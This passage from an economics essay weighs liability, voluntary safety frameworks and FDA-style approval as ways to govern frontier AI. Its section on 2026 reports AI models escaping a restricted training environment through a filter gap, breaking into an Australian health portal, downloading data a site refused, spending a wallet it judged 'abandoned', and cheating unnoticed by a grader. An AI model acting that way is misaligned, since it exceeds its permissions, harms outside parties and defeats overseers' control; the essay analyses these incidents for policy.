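With smaller harms, the same firm can be too cautious. Suppose H is $50 billion, which the firm can pay in full, and p is 6%. The firm expects to pay $3 billion, more than it would earn, so it shelves a product that would have left society $3 billion better off. This happens because customers receive much of the benefit of a good product. A government that worries about both errors should therefore reserve any power to block releases for harms too large for the developer to pay for.

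The model leaves out conscience and the fear of prison, either of which might stop a manager who expected to profit from a dangerous release. On the other hand, it treats A as fixed, when much of an AI company's value is expected future sales that a disaster would wipe out. It also assumes that everyone agrees about p, but nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe to within a factor of three, which is roughly the gap between 0.6% and 2%. If several firms make their own estimates, the most optimistic one will tend to release first.

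### How a race raises the cost of waiting

Competition makes delay more expensive. Suppose two firms are each about to release a model like the one above, and six more weeks of work would cut either model's p from 1% to 0.5%. Waiting would save a firm $500 million in expected payments. If both firms wait, each loses $50 million in delayed sales and ends up $450 million better off. If only one waits, it loses $1 billion in business to the other and ends up $500 million worse off.

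Each firm does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. If its rival releases, waiting costs it $500 million. If its rival waits, it gains $1 billion by releasing now but only $450 million by also waiting. Both firms therefore release, though both would have preferred that both wait. A binding rule that delayed both would help them as well as the public, which is one reason a developer might sincerely ask for regulation.

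Developers' own statements suggest that competitive pressure is real. Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Its CEO, Amodei, called this a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, found that every such call depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms each could verify. The proposals did not say what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it could end.

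### Courts or regulators

Liability and regulation are alternative ways to make a firm take account of harm to others. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), Shavell proposes four tests for choosing between them: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

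Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, because they chose the training data, ran the tests and can see how customers use the product. Officials who set precautions with less information will often require the wrong ones, so for most AI products it makes sense to let the developer choose the precautions and pay for the harm if it chooses badly. But developers don't always know what their models have done. OpenAI took months to discover many of the incidents it disclosed in 2026. Liability also works best when victims notice the harm and can tell how it happened. The Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites only because OpenAI emailed to report it.

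Whether a firm can pay depends on the size of the harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. A court can handle such a case because the victim is identifiable and the defendant has plenty of money, though the family still has to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death. Damages from a pandemic that began with a model's advice would bankrupt any developer. Economists call a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". Shavell's 2008 entry lists several remedies besides regulation, such as requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets before taking part in a dangerous activity, prosecuting those responsible, and making someone with control over the firm liable too.

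A developer may also escape a lawsuit. A criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital is unlikely to reveal which model helped, and may have used several. Courts can sometimes compensate by raising damages. If victims succeed only a quarter of the time, making the firm pay four times the harm in those cases restores the right incentive on average. That works for small harms, but it does not add to the deterrent against a catastrophe if the firm could not pay even the original damages.

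Lawsuits cost nothing until someone suffers harm, while an approval agency must examine every covered model, including the harmless ones. When people do sue, lawyers, courts and the time of those involved cost a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive, according to estimates Shavell cites. An agency for frontier models would deal with only a handful of companies, so its main burden would be the delay to good products.

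These tests favour leaving most AI products to the courts and adding regulation for catastrophic risks, without abandoning liability for the most dangerous models. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), shows that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using one. Neither reduces risk by the right amount alone, because regulators lack perfect information and firms sometimes escape paying for harm they cause.

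This is an argument for regulation, but not necessarily for government approval. A tax based on the expected harm would also affect a firm that could not pay after a disaster, because the firm would pay the tax beforehand, although officials would need to estimate p to set it. Mandatory testing with large fines might work too. The case for approval depends on the harm being so large and so hard to reverse that officials have to prevent the release.

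### Voluntary safety frameworks

Some developers already promise to hold back dangerous models. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), a review by independent experts, notes that twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but that implementation can be mixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A typical framework lists abilities that would pose severe risks, describes how the company will protect a model with those abilities from theft and misuse, and sets conditions for halting its deployment.

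OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company intends to sell the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, with a board committee overseeing their decisions. The leaders who decide whether the safeguards suffice would therefore also have to answer to investors for a delay.

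A framework is also hard to enforce when the company that wrote it decides what it means. In 2026 critics accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to test. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

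Two assessments have measured how well companies keep their voluntary commitments, and both have important limits. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models in tests, and looked for evidence that each company had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

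The scores are low partly because a company received a zero if the researchers found no public evidence, and a sensible company might keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Some signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, also do not mainly develop frontier models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each scored at least 60%. The findings of Wang and colleagues are therefore better evidence about whether the commitments could be verified than about whether companies kept them. Two years after the White House announced the commitments, the public still could not tell whether companies had kept many of them, because nobody had set up a way to check.

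The Future of Life Institute's assessment is more recent and more critical. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel includes prominent advocates of stronger AI regulation and graded companies against its own absolute standard, so the grades reflect the panel's preferences as much as the companies' conduct. The institute also had to assume that official company reports were truthful.

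The assessment's findings about particular promises are stronger evidence than its grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic replaced its commitment to stop with a commitment to *consider* stopping, depending partly on what its competitors did. The companies kept publishing documents and running tests but retreated from the promise that would hurt them most if a rival did not match it, as we would expect from the example of two racing firms.

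The panel also found almost no independent review of the companies' own safety evaluations. Some developers paid their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Companies have been under more pressure to get independent review since the White House accord, which includes a request that signatories hire outside auditors.

Parts of these frameworks are no longer voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses risks under California's law and the EU AI Act. It covers released models and, in some cases, models OpenAI uses internally that might circumvent oversight. These legal requirements make it harder to tell how developers would behave without regulation, since some of their recent caution may be meant to comply with current law or influence future laws.

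### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos in April, which no American law required, is the best evidence for self-restraint. The company gave the model to a small group of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing to give the software industry time to prepare, as the programmer Simon Willison explained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered the model to an approved list of customers and gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows that it continued to limit later versions to vetted organisations.

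The restriction cost Anthropic sales, at least in the short run, but it also advertised how capable the model was. Anthropic also had unusually strong reasons to prevent cyberattacks. If criminals had used Mythos to break into banks and software companies, many of the victims would have been Anthropic's customers, and they would have known whom to blame. Anthropic's restraint is encouraging, but it is therefore weaker evidence of how a developer would treat a risk that falls on strangers and is harder to trace.

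OpenAI gave up time as well as sales. In August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training with rewards for completing tasks) of its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes these decisions to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI acted before it was certain about Astra, much as its framework would suggest. The company said that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that its expanded monitoring would add roughly 20% to the cost of the computation being monitored.

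Anthropic did not follow, having argued a few days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. They did so through internet access that someone had mistakenly left available, not by breaking out of a closed environment, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. In November Anthropic disclosed the six-week delay to its next model, which Lotz describes as a precaution to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, not a response to any incident.

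OpenAI's August measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up. The system meant to shut it down failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. By November it had a central system that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The 11-day pause was responsible and gave up time in a close race, but better preparation might have prevented the failure that led to it.

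By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its models had misbehaved. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and used them to finish a task.

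OpenAI's training may have encouraged this behaviour. In the hospital case, a second AI model graded the first one's work and marked some of its answers correct. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, argues that a grader that misses cheating rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. A company that relied on its graders would have seen a model that seemed to be improving, and would have had no reason to slow down.

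The public can wait a long time to hear about such failures. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told the government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address that receives security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents released in parliament.

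The agent did little harm, reaching aggregated statistics but no individual's medical records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and the delay "utterly unacceptable", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would consider criminal charges and ask why Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach. Officials were also slow. Nobody at the agency read the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days. Anthropic's proposed 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents would probably not have helped, because nobody was hurt and no model was stolen.

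OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these cases, since a company that wanted only to protect its reputation could have searched less thoroughly. But it started the disclosure page after the Hugging Face break-in became public, and the page was incomplete. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed, according to *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026).

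The theory of underinvestment would predict this timing. Before August, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. It expanded the monitoring after an embarrassing failure showed what the gaps could lead to. Most industries learn about safety this way, which works well when the first failures are small but offers no protection against a catastrophic first failure.

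### Can competition raise standards?

Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". When engineers choose to work at Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is "very real" and presents the Race to the Top as a way to counteract it.

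The theory is plausible where skilled people are scarce and can see what a company does. It fits the spread of safety frameworks, and it fits OpenAI's and Anthropic's practice of giving some new models to selected partners before everyone else. Amodei also points out that after Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, the White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. But he has an obvious interest in the argument, because it justifies building the technology he warns about. None of these examples proves that competition caused the change. Companies may have adopted frameworks because they expected legislation, and may have restricted their models because the models had become more dangerous.

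Imitation can also lower standards, because rivals that copy a leader's good practices can also cite its retreats. An expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel said that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The mechanism also depends on outsiders being able to see what a company does. A job candidate can easily find out whether a company publishes a safety framework, but not whether it checks all its training runs for misbehaviour. OpenAI's gaps were in work that outsiders could not see.

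Amodei also recognises that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. To keep its lead, Anthropic has to keep making better models, and each one gives competitors a reason to hurry. He thinks the company's record justifies the strategy, and says it has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now treats voluntary action as sufficient. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI admits that its own documents do not yet meet the standard of aviation or nuclear power. Amodei wants Congress to legislate and has offered some first steps in the meantime. One is an experimental 14-day wait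 between Anthropic training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. This will be a useful test of his theory, because the wait delays a leading developer and rivals have so far had little time to decide whether to copy it.

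## Why an approving agency may be too strict or too lax

OpenAI and Anthropic now want governments to set rules, but the officials who would enforce them have incentives too, which depend largely on which of their mistakes people notice. A *wrongful approval* lets a bad product through, and a *wrongful refusal* blocks or delays a good one. Both can lead to deaths, but a wrongful approval is far more likely to end an official's career.

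### Visible and invisible victims

If an FDA-approved drug kills people, doctors can often identify the victims, and journalists can find out who signed the approval. But patients die of the disease they already had when the FDA keeps a good drug off the market, and their families rarely learn that a treatment existed. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article published by the free-market foundation FEE, calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard".

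Politicians add to the pressure on regulators to be strict. In the 1970s the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, told senators that Congress had held so many hearings to criticise approvals that his staff had not tried to count them, but that they could not find one in the agency's history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. Seidman quotes this complaint and largely agrees with it in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 article on drug regulation. Awards also encourage caution. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who had kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market. She deserved it, but an official who approves a good drug a year early is unlikely to get one.

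The FDA approved no new heart and circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff told Seidman that one official who could block them distrusted everything the drug companies told him and thought enough drugs were already on sale. Meanwhile, British doctors could prescribe practolol and oxprenolol to some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not tolerate propranolol, the similar drug available in America.

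*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett's proposal of May 2026, cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. It predicts that requiring approval for AI models would do similar harm across the whole economy. The history is more mixed, however, because doctors discovered further side effects of two beta blockers, practolol and oxprenolol, once British patients were taking them.

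Seidman also points out that attention to visible victims can make a government too lax. People will spend almost any amount to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little on making mines safer, because nobody knows in advance which miners the safety work would save. AI regulation may resemble mine safety more than drug approval in this respect. A hospital that is hacked may never learn which model helped the hackers, whereas a developer whose flagship model is stuck in review can complain to the press. For many AI risks, the most visible victim of the agency's decisions may therefore be the company it turned down.

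### The agency's decision rule

Officials face a calculation like the firm's in the last section, with blame in place of money. As before, society gains from a release when the probability of disaster (p) is below the benefit (B) divided by the harm (H):

p < B/H.

Officials do not receive B or suffer most of H. Suppose instead that they feel a share *a* of the blame for harm and a share *b* of the blame for lost benefits. Approving the product costs them a × p × H in expected blame, and refusing it costs them b × B. They will approve when a × p × H < b × B, which means when

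p < (b/a) × (B/H).

Only the ratio b/a matters. Officials who feel little blame for anything will still decide correctly if they feel it equally for both mistakes. But if b/a is one fifth, the agency is five times too strict. In the earlier example, where B was $6 billion and H was $1 trillion, society benefits from a release whenever the risk of disaster is below 0.6%, but this agency would approve it only if the risk were below 0.12%.

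If a president demands quick approvals and dismisses officials who delay them, b/a can rise above one. At a ratio of three, the agency would approve any product with a risk below 1.8%. The firm in that example would have released its product at any risk below 2%, so the agency would delay every release but block only products with risks between 1.8% and 2%.

A strict agency can do more good than no agency. The one that insists on 0.12% wrongly refuses products with risks between 0.12% and 0.6%. If the risks are evenly spread over that range, each refusal costs society $2.4 billion on average. The agency also stops products with risks between 0.6% and 2%, which the firm would have released, and this saves an average of $7 billion per product. It therefore does net harm only if it refuses at least about three good products for every bad one it stops. That could easily happen, since most products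 are probably fairly safe.

The same ratio determines how long officials keep testing. Another month of tests delays some benefits and prevents some expected harm. Officials with a b/a of one fifth will keep testing until the last month prevents only one dollar of expected harm for every five dollars of benefits it delays. They can do a lot of damage without ever refusing a product, and a long review is easier to defend than a refusal.

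Blame has an upper limit, as does the money a firm can pay. An official can lose a job and a reputation only once, so a disaster that kills a million people does not bring a thousand times the blame of one that kills a thousand. Suppose blame stops rising when the harm reaches $100 billion. For a $1 trillion disaster, *a* then falls to a tenth of its usual value, and an agency that is too strict by a factor of five about ordinary harms is too lax by a factor of two about the disaster. Conscience and fear for their own families may make officials more careful, as they may with managers. Still, the usual argument that regulators are too cautious is least reliable for catastrophes, which are the main reason to have an approval agency.

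An agency's leaders can make it stricter or more lax without changing the law. In the early 1970s, FDA leaders appointed under President Nixon decided that some reviewers had become too hostile to drug companies, and sidelined those reviewers. Eleven FDA scientists complained that their superiors always backed them when they recommended approval and often harassed them when they raised doubts. An official investigation concluded in 1977 that the leaders had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods, but it did not find that the industry controlled the agency. The leaders themselves had come to believe that the FDA should make approval easier.

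### What happened after the 1962 drug law

The best-known attempt to measure the cost of drug approval concerns the amendments that Congress passed in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, to the 1938 law on drug safety. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell its drug unless the FDA objected within a fixed period. The amendments removed the time limit, required proof that the drug worked, and gave the FDA control over tests on people. Applications had already been growing for years, and they became far longer. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, and just over 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

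Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted the drugs introduced each year that contained a chemical never before sold as a medicine. The average fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate how many would have been introduced without the law, he fitted a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962, using the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model projected 41 new drugs a year for the later period, so Peltzman attributed the entire drop to the law. A comparison with Britain, where regulators were less strict, provides a rough check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

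A drop in new drugs would benefit consumers if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman checked for this in several sources, including evaluations by the American Medical Association. By his deliberately harsh reading, 16 of 80 drugs introduced in 1960–62 were ineffective or a worse buy than an alternative, compared with 9 of 94 introduced in 1964–70. This apparent improvement could have been chance. He also found that doctors had never spent much on the bad drugs and tended to abandon them within a few years. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done about as well as the law, and that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. In Seidman's summary, the law saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs and cost consumers $350–450 million.

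FDA officials attacked the study at Senate hearings in 1973. They correctly noted that the decline had begun before 1962, but Peltzman's model already accounted for that. Their better argument was that the total number of new drugs mattered less than the number of important ones, which they said had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman replied that officials had chosen the important drugs subjectively, and that an unpublished version of their list showed a significant drop. Senator Gaylord Nelson objected to using sales as evidence of a drug's value, since doctors often prescribe badly. An economist working for a government review panel later concluded that the evidence did not support a firm judgement either way.

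The size of the loss seems uncertain, because Peltzman's model rests on 15 annual observations and thalidomide might have made companies more careful even without a new law. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because the law made drugs much more expensive to develop and the comparison with Britain supports the same conclusion.

The study is less relevant to AI than opponents of approval sometimes suggest, because it measures the cost of making companies prove that drugs work, and the main AI proposals do not require developers to prove that a model is useful. Peltzman left safety out of the 1973 paper and treated it in a larger study, where he compared the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances. He thought the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor long delayed any extraordinary drug, but that it went too far in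 avoiding risk. As Seidman observes, this analysis of safety was highly speculative.

The FDA can move quickly when the victims of delay are visible. During the Covid-19 pandemic, everyone could see people dying of the disease, and officials accelerated the approval of vaccines. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent economic study of drug regulation, finds that the faster approval had "unprecedented net benefits".

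### One standard for every disease

An unbiased regulator can still be too strict with some products and too lax with others if it holds them all to the same standard. In drug trials, the usual standard is a 2.5% limit on the chance of approving a drug that does not work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, found that the limit that would do patients the least harm overall depends on the disease.

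In a working-paper version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) assume that a new drug has an even chance of working. If the FDA approves a drug that does not work, patients suffer side effects for nothing. On a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), they rate this harm at 0.07 per patient, the average severity of harm from medical treatment in the United States. If the FDA rejects a drug that works, patients go on suffering from the disease. They measure this harm by the severity of the disease, which they calculate from deaths and years of disability. It is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They add the harm that a larger trial does by exposing more people to a bad drug or delaying a good one. They then choose the trial size and the limit that together minimise the expected harm.

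For pancreatic cancer, wrongly rejecting a drug does about ten times as much harm per patient as wrongly approving one, because most patients will die soon whatever happens and have little to lose from a drug that fails. The best limit in the published version is between 23.9% and 27.8%, so the standard 2.5% is about ten times too strict. Prostate cancer is usually much less deadly, and its best limit is between 1.2% and 1.5%. The standard is nearly twice that, which makes it too lax.

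The working paper covers 25 diseases, and by its figures the usual limit is too strict for 20 and too lax for five, including diabetes and breast cancer. These proportions can't be generalized to all FDA decisions, because the paper covers the diseases that kill the most people, for which a new drug is worth the most, and assumes the same side effects for every drug. The limits should also be tighter if fewer than half of new drugs work. But the basic finding doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because B/H varies from product to product and a fixed standard doesn't adjust for that.

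An AI agency could easily make the mistake of testing all models the same way. Tests suited to a model that might help design a virus would be far too strict for one that can only translate documents. A general-purpose model can be useful to some customers and dangerous in the hands of others, so officials could approve it for some customers first. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who criticised the FDA in the 1970s, similarly proposed releasing drugs earlier, but only to doctors and institutions equipped to monitor the patients.

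### Deadlines and haste

In 1992 Congress tried to speed up the FDA's reviews with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies began to pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers. The fees may also have given the industry leverage over its regulator. In return, the FDA had to decide nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for drugs that promised a significant advance and 12 months, later cut to ten, for most others. Missing the target put tens of millions of dollars at risk. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

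Once the FDA had review deadlines, its officials began to approve drugs just before time ran out. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance that a drug still under review would be approved was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the deadlines, approval had been relatively unlikely in the sixth month.

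Daniel Carpenter and fellow researchers Zucker and Avorn had already studied whether the rush made drugs less safe. Their 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious label. They originally reported such problems in 14% of drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of the rest. FDA staff found errors, and Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but complained that the FDA's own records had missed many more. The corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, were 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others.

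Those percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few cases could change the result. The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and more kinds of safety problem. It found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Data on advisory committees suggested that this happens because officials short of time skimp on the final discussions about warnings and risk management.

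Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also dispute this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say the 2012 data contain clear errors and the analysis omits obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a reason to defend the agency, but the objection is serious. A drug with unclear evidence may keep reviewers busy until the deadline and also be more likely to cause safety problems later, even if the deadline caused neither. The evidence that deadlines change when officials decide is much stronger than the evidence that they make the decisions worse.

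Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines may be worth having even if they do some harm, because patients get good drugs sooner. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn proposed "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times. Adding reviewers can shorten a review without removing any of the work.

Carpenter and his colleagues argue that an agency wants to protect its long-run reputation for reliable expertise, not just to avoid blame, which gives it a reason to get decisions right. It also wants money, staff and a reputation for acting promptly. A missed deadline is obvious and Congress can punish it at once, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. An agency that cares about its reputation will therefore neglect the mistakes its audience is slowest to discover.

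This suggests that helping people discover both kinds of mistakes would make agencies better. In 1973 FDA officials assured the Senate that Americans were not missing any valuable drug whose safety and effectiveness companies had adequately shown. Wardell then compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States, one by one, and in effect revealed some of the harm done by keeping drugs off the market. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau, Richard Crout, appeared beside him at a hearing and withdrew the claim. Wardell told the same hearing that the agency had "improved markedly" in the previous two and a half years.

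### What delay costs in AI

Drug companies can sell a successful medicine for many years, so a ten-month review takes up a small part of its useful life. AI advances much faster. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The measure covers mainly software tasks and uses the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At that rate, the length would grow about sevenfold during a ten-month review.

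| Length of review | Growth in task length during the review |
|---|---|
| 30 days | about 21% |
| 6 months (the FDA's priority deadline) | about 3 times |
| 10 months (its standard deadline) | about 7 times |
| 1 year | about 10 times |

If every model is held for 30 days before release, the public always uses models 30 days older than it otherwise would. The delay does not slow progress as long as developers can work on the next model in the meantime. A law that required permission before each stage of training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, could do far more to slow progress, because each delay would push back everything that followed.

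AI capabilities are growing rapidly, which is a good reason to keep reviews short. After a year's wait, customers would receive a model that its developer had long since surpassed, and foreign competitors who did not have to wait could have overtaken it. People defending software against cyberattacks would be fixing it with last year's tools. The most capable models would also spend longer in use only inside the companies that built them. Helen Toner of Georgetown University notes, in comments reproduced by the advocacy group Encode, that barriers to release do nothing to reduce the risk from this internal use.

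The same growth is also a reason for caution. Officials cannot rely much on a developer's good record if its model of a year ago could handle tasks only a tenth as long. A more capable model can do more damage if officials wrongly approve it, and banks, hospitals and police forces have less time to adapt before the next one arrives. Growth raises both B and H, so we can't tell from the doubling time alone whether a review should be longer or shorter.

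How long a review should last depends on what another month of testing would achieve. If the model worth $6 billion in the earlier example delivers that benefit evenly over a year before a better one replaces it, each month of delay costs $500 million. If the worst disaster would cost $1 trillion, another month is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.05 percentage points, say from 0.5% to 0.44%. If the worst disaster would cost $10 billion, the month would have to cut the risk by more than five percentage points, which is hardly possible for a product that was reasonably safe to begin with. Long reviews make sense only for models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and only while officials are still learning from the tests.

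An AI agency that took five to nine years to review a product, like the aircraft reviews Castro cites, would be useless. Five years at METR's rate would mean almost 17 doublings, or a hundred-thousandfold increase, and nobody can plan for that. But the FAA does its review while the manufacturer is designing and testing the aircraft, so much of that time would pass even without a review.

Legislators also decide how long a review may take. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to object, which could be extended to 180. The 1962 law removed the limit, and the 1992 law set new deadlines and provided the staff to meet them. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that favours stronger regulation of AI companies, recommends drawing lessons from the FDA rather than treating it as a road map. One of the more useful lessons is that Congress has changed the FDA's timetable and made the agency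 faster, though Castro is right that agencies tend to be slow.

A short deadline for AI would still bring the risk that Carpenter describes. An understaffed agency with 30 days would probably run the easy tests first and reach the hard ones in the final week. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, worries in the same article that government approval might make people less vigilant about problems after release. If so, a hurried approval would be especially dangerous, because users would be trusting a judgement that officials had not had time to make properly.

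Legislators would also have to decide what happens on day 31 if officials have not finished the review. Under the 1938 drug law, the drug could then go on sale, but after 1962 the company had to keep waiting. Automatic release makes sense for a model whose worst failure would be harmful but limited. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the agency should be able to extend the review, but it should have to explain publicly which test is unfinished and how long it will take.

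## How companies can capture the agency that approves them

Regulatory capture can grow out of officials' regular contact with companies, but the economist George Stigler thought it usually started earlier. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry generally seeks out its own regulation and benefits most from it, and that rules that seriously hurt an industry are exceptions. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but people have associated the phrase with it ever since.

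Stigler listed four things that an industry may want from the state: money, control over who can enter the business, restrictions on competing products, and help in fixing prices. Money attracts newcomers who claim a share of it, while a rule that keeps newcomers out protects the firms already there. Much of his evidence came from licensing. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let a single new major carrier start since it was created in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for interstate licences, while the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

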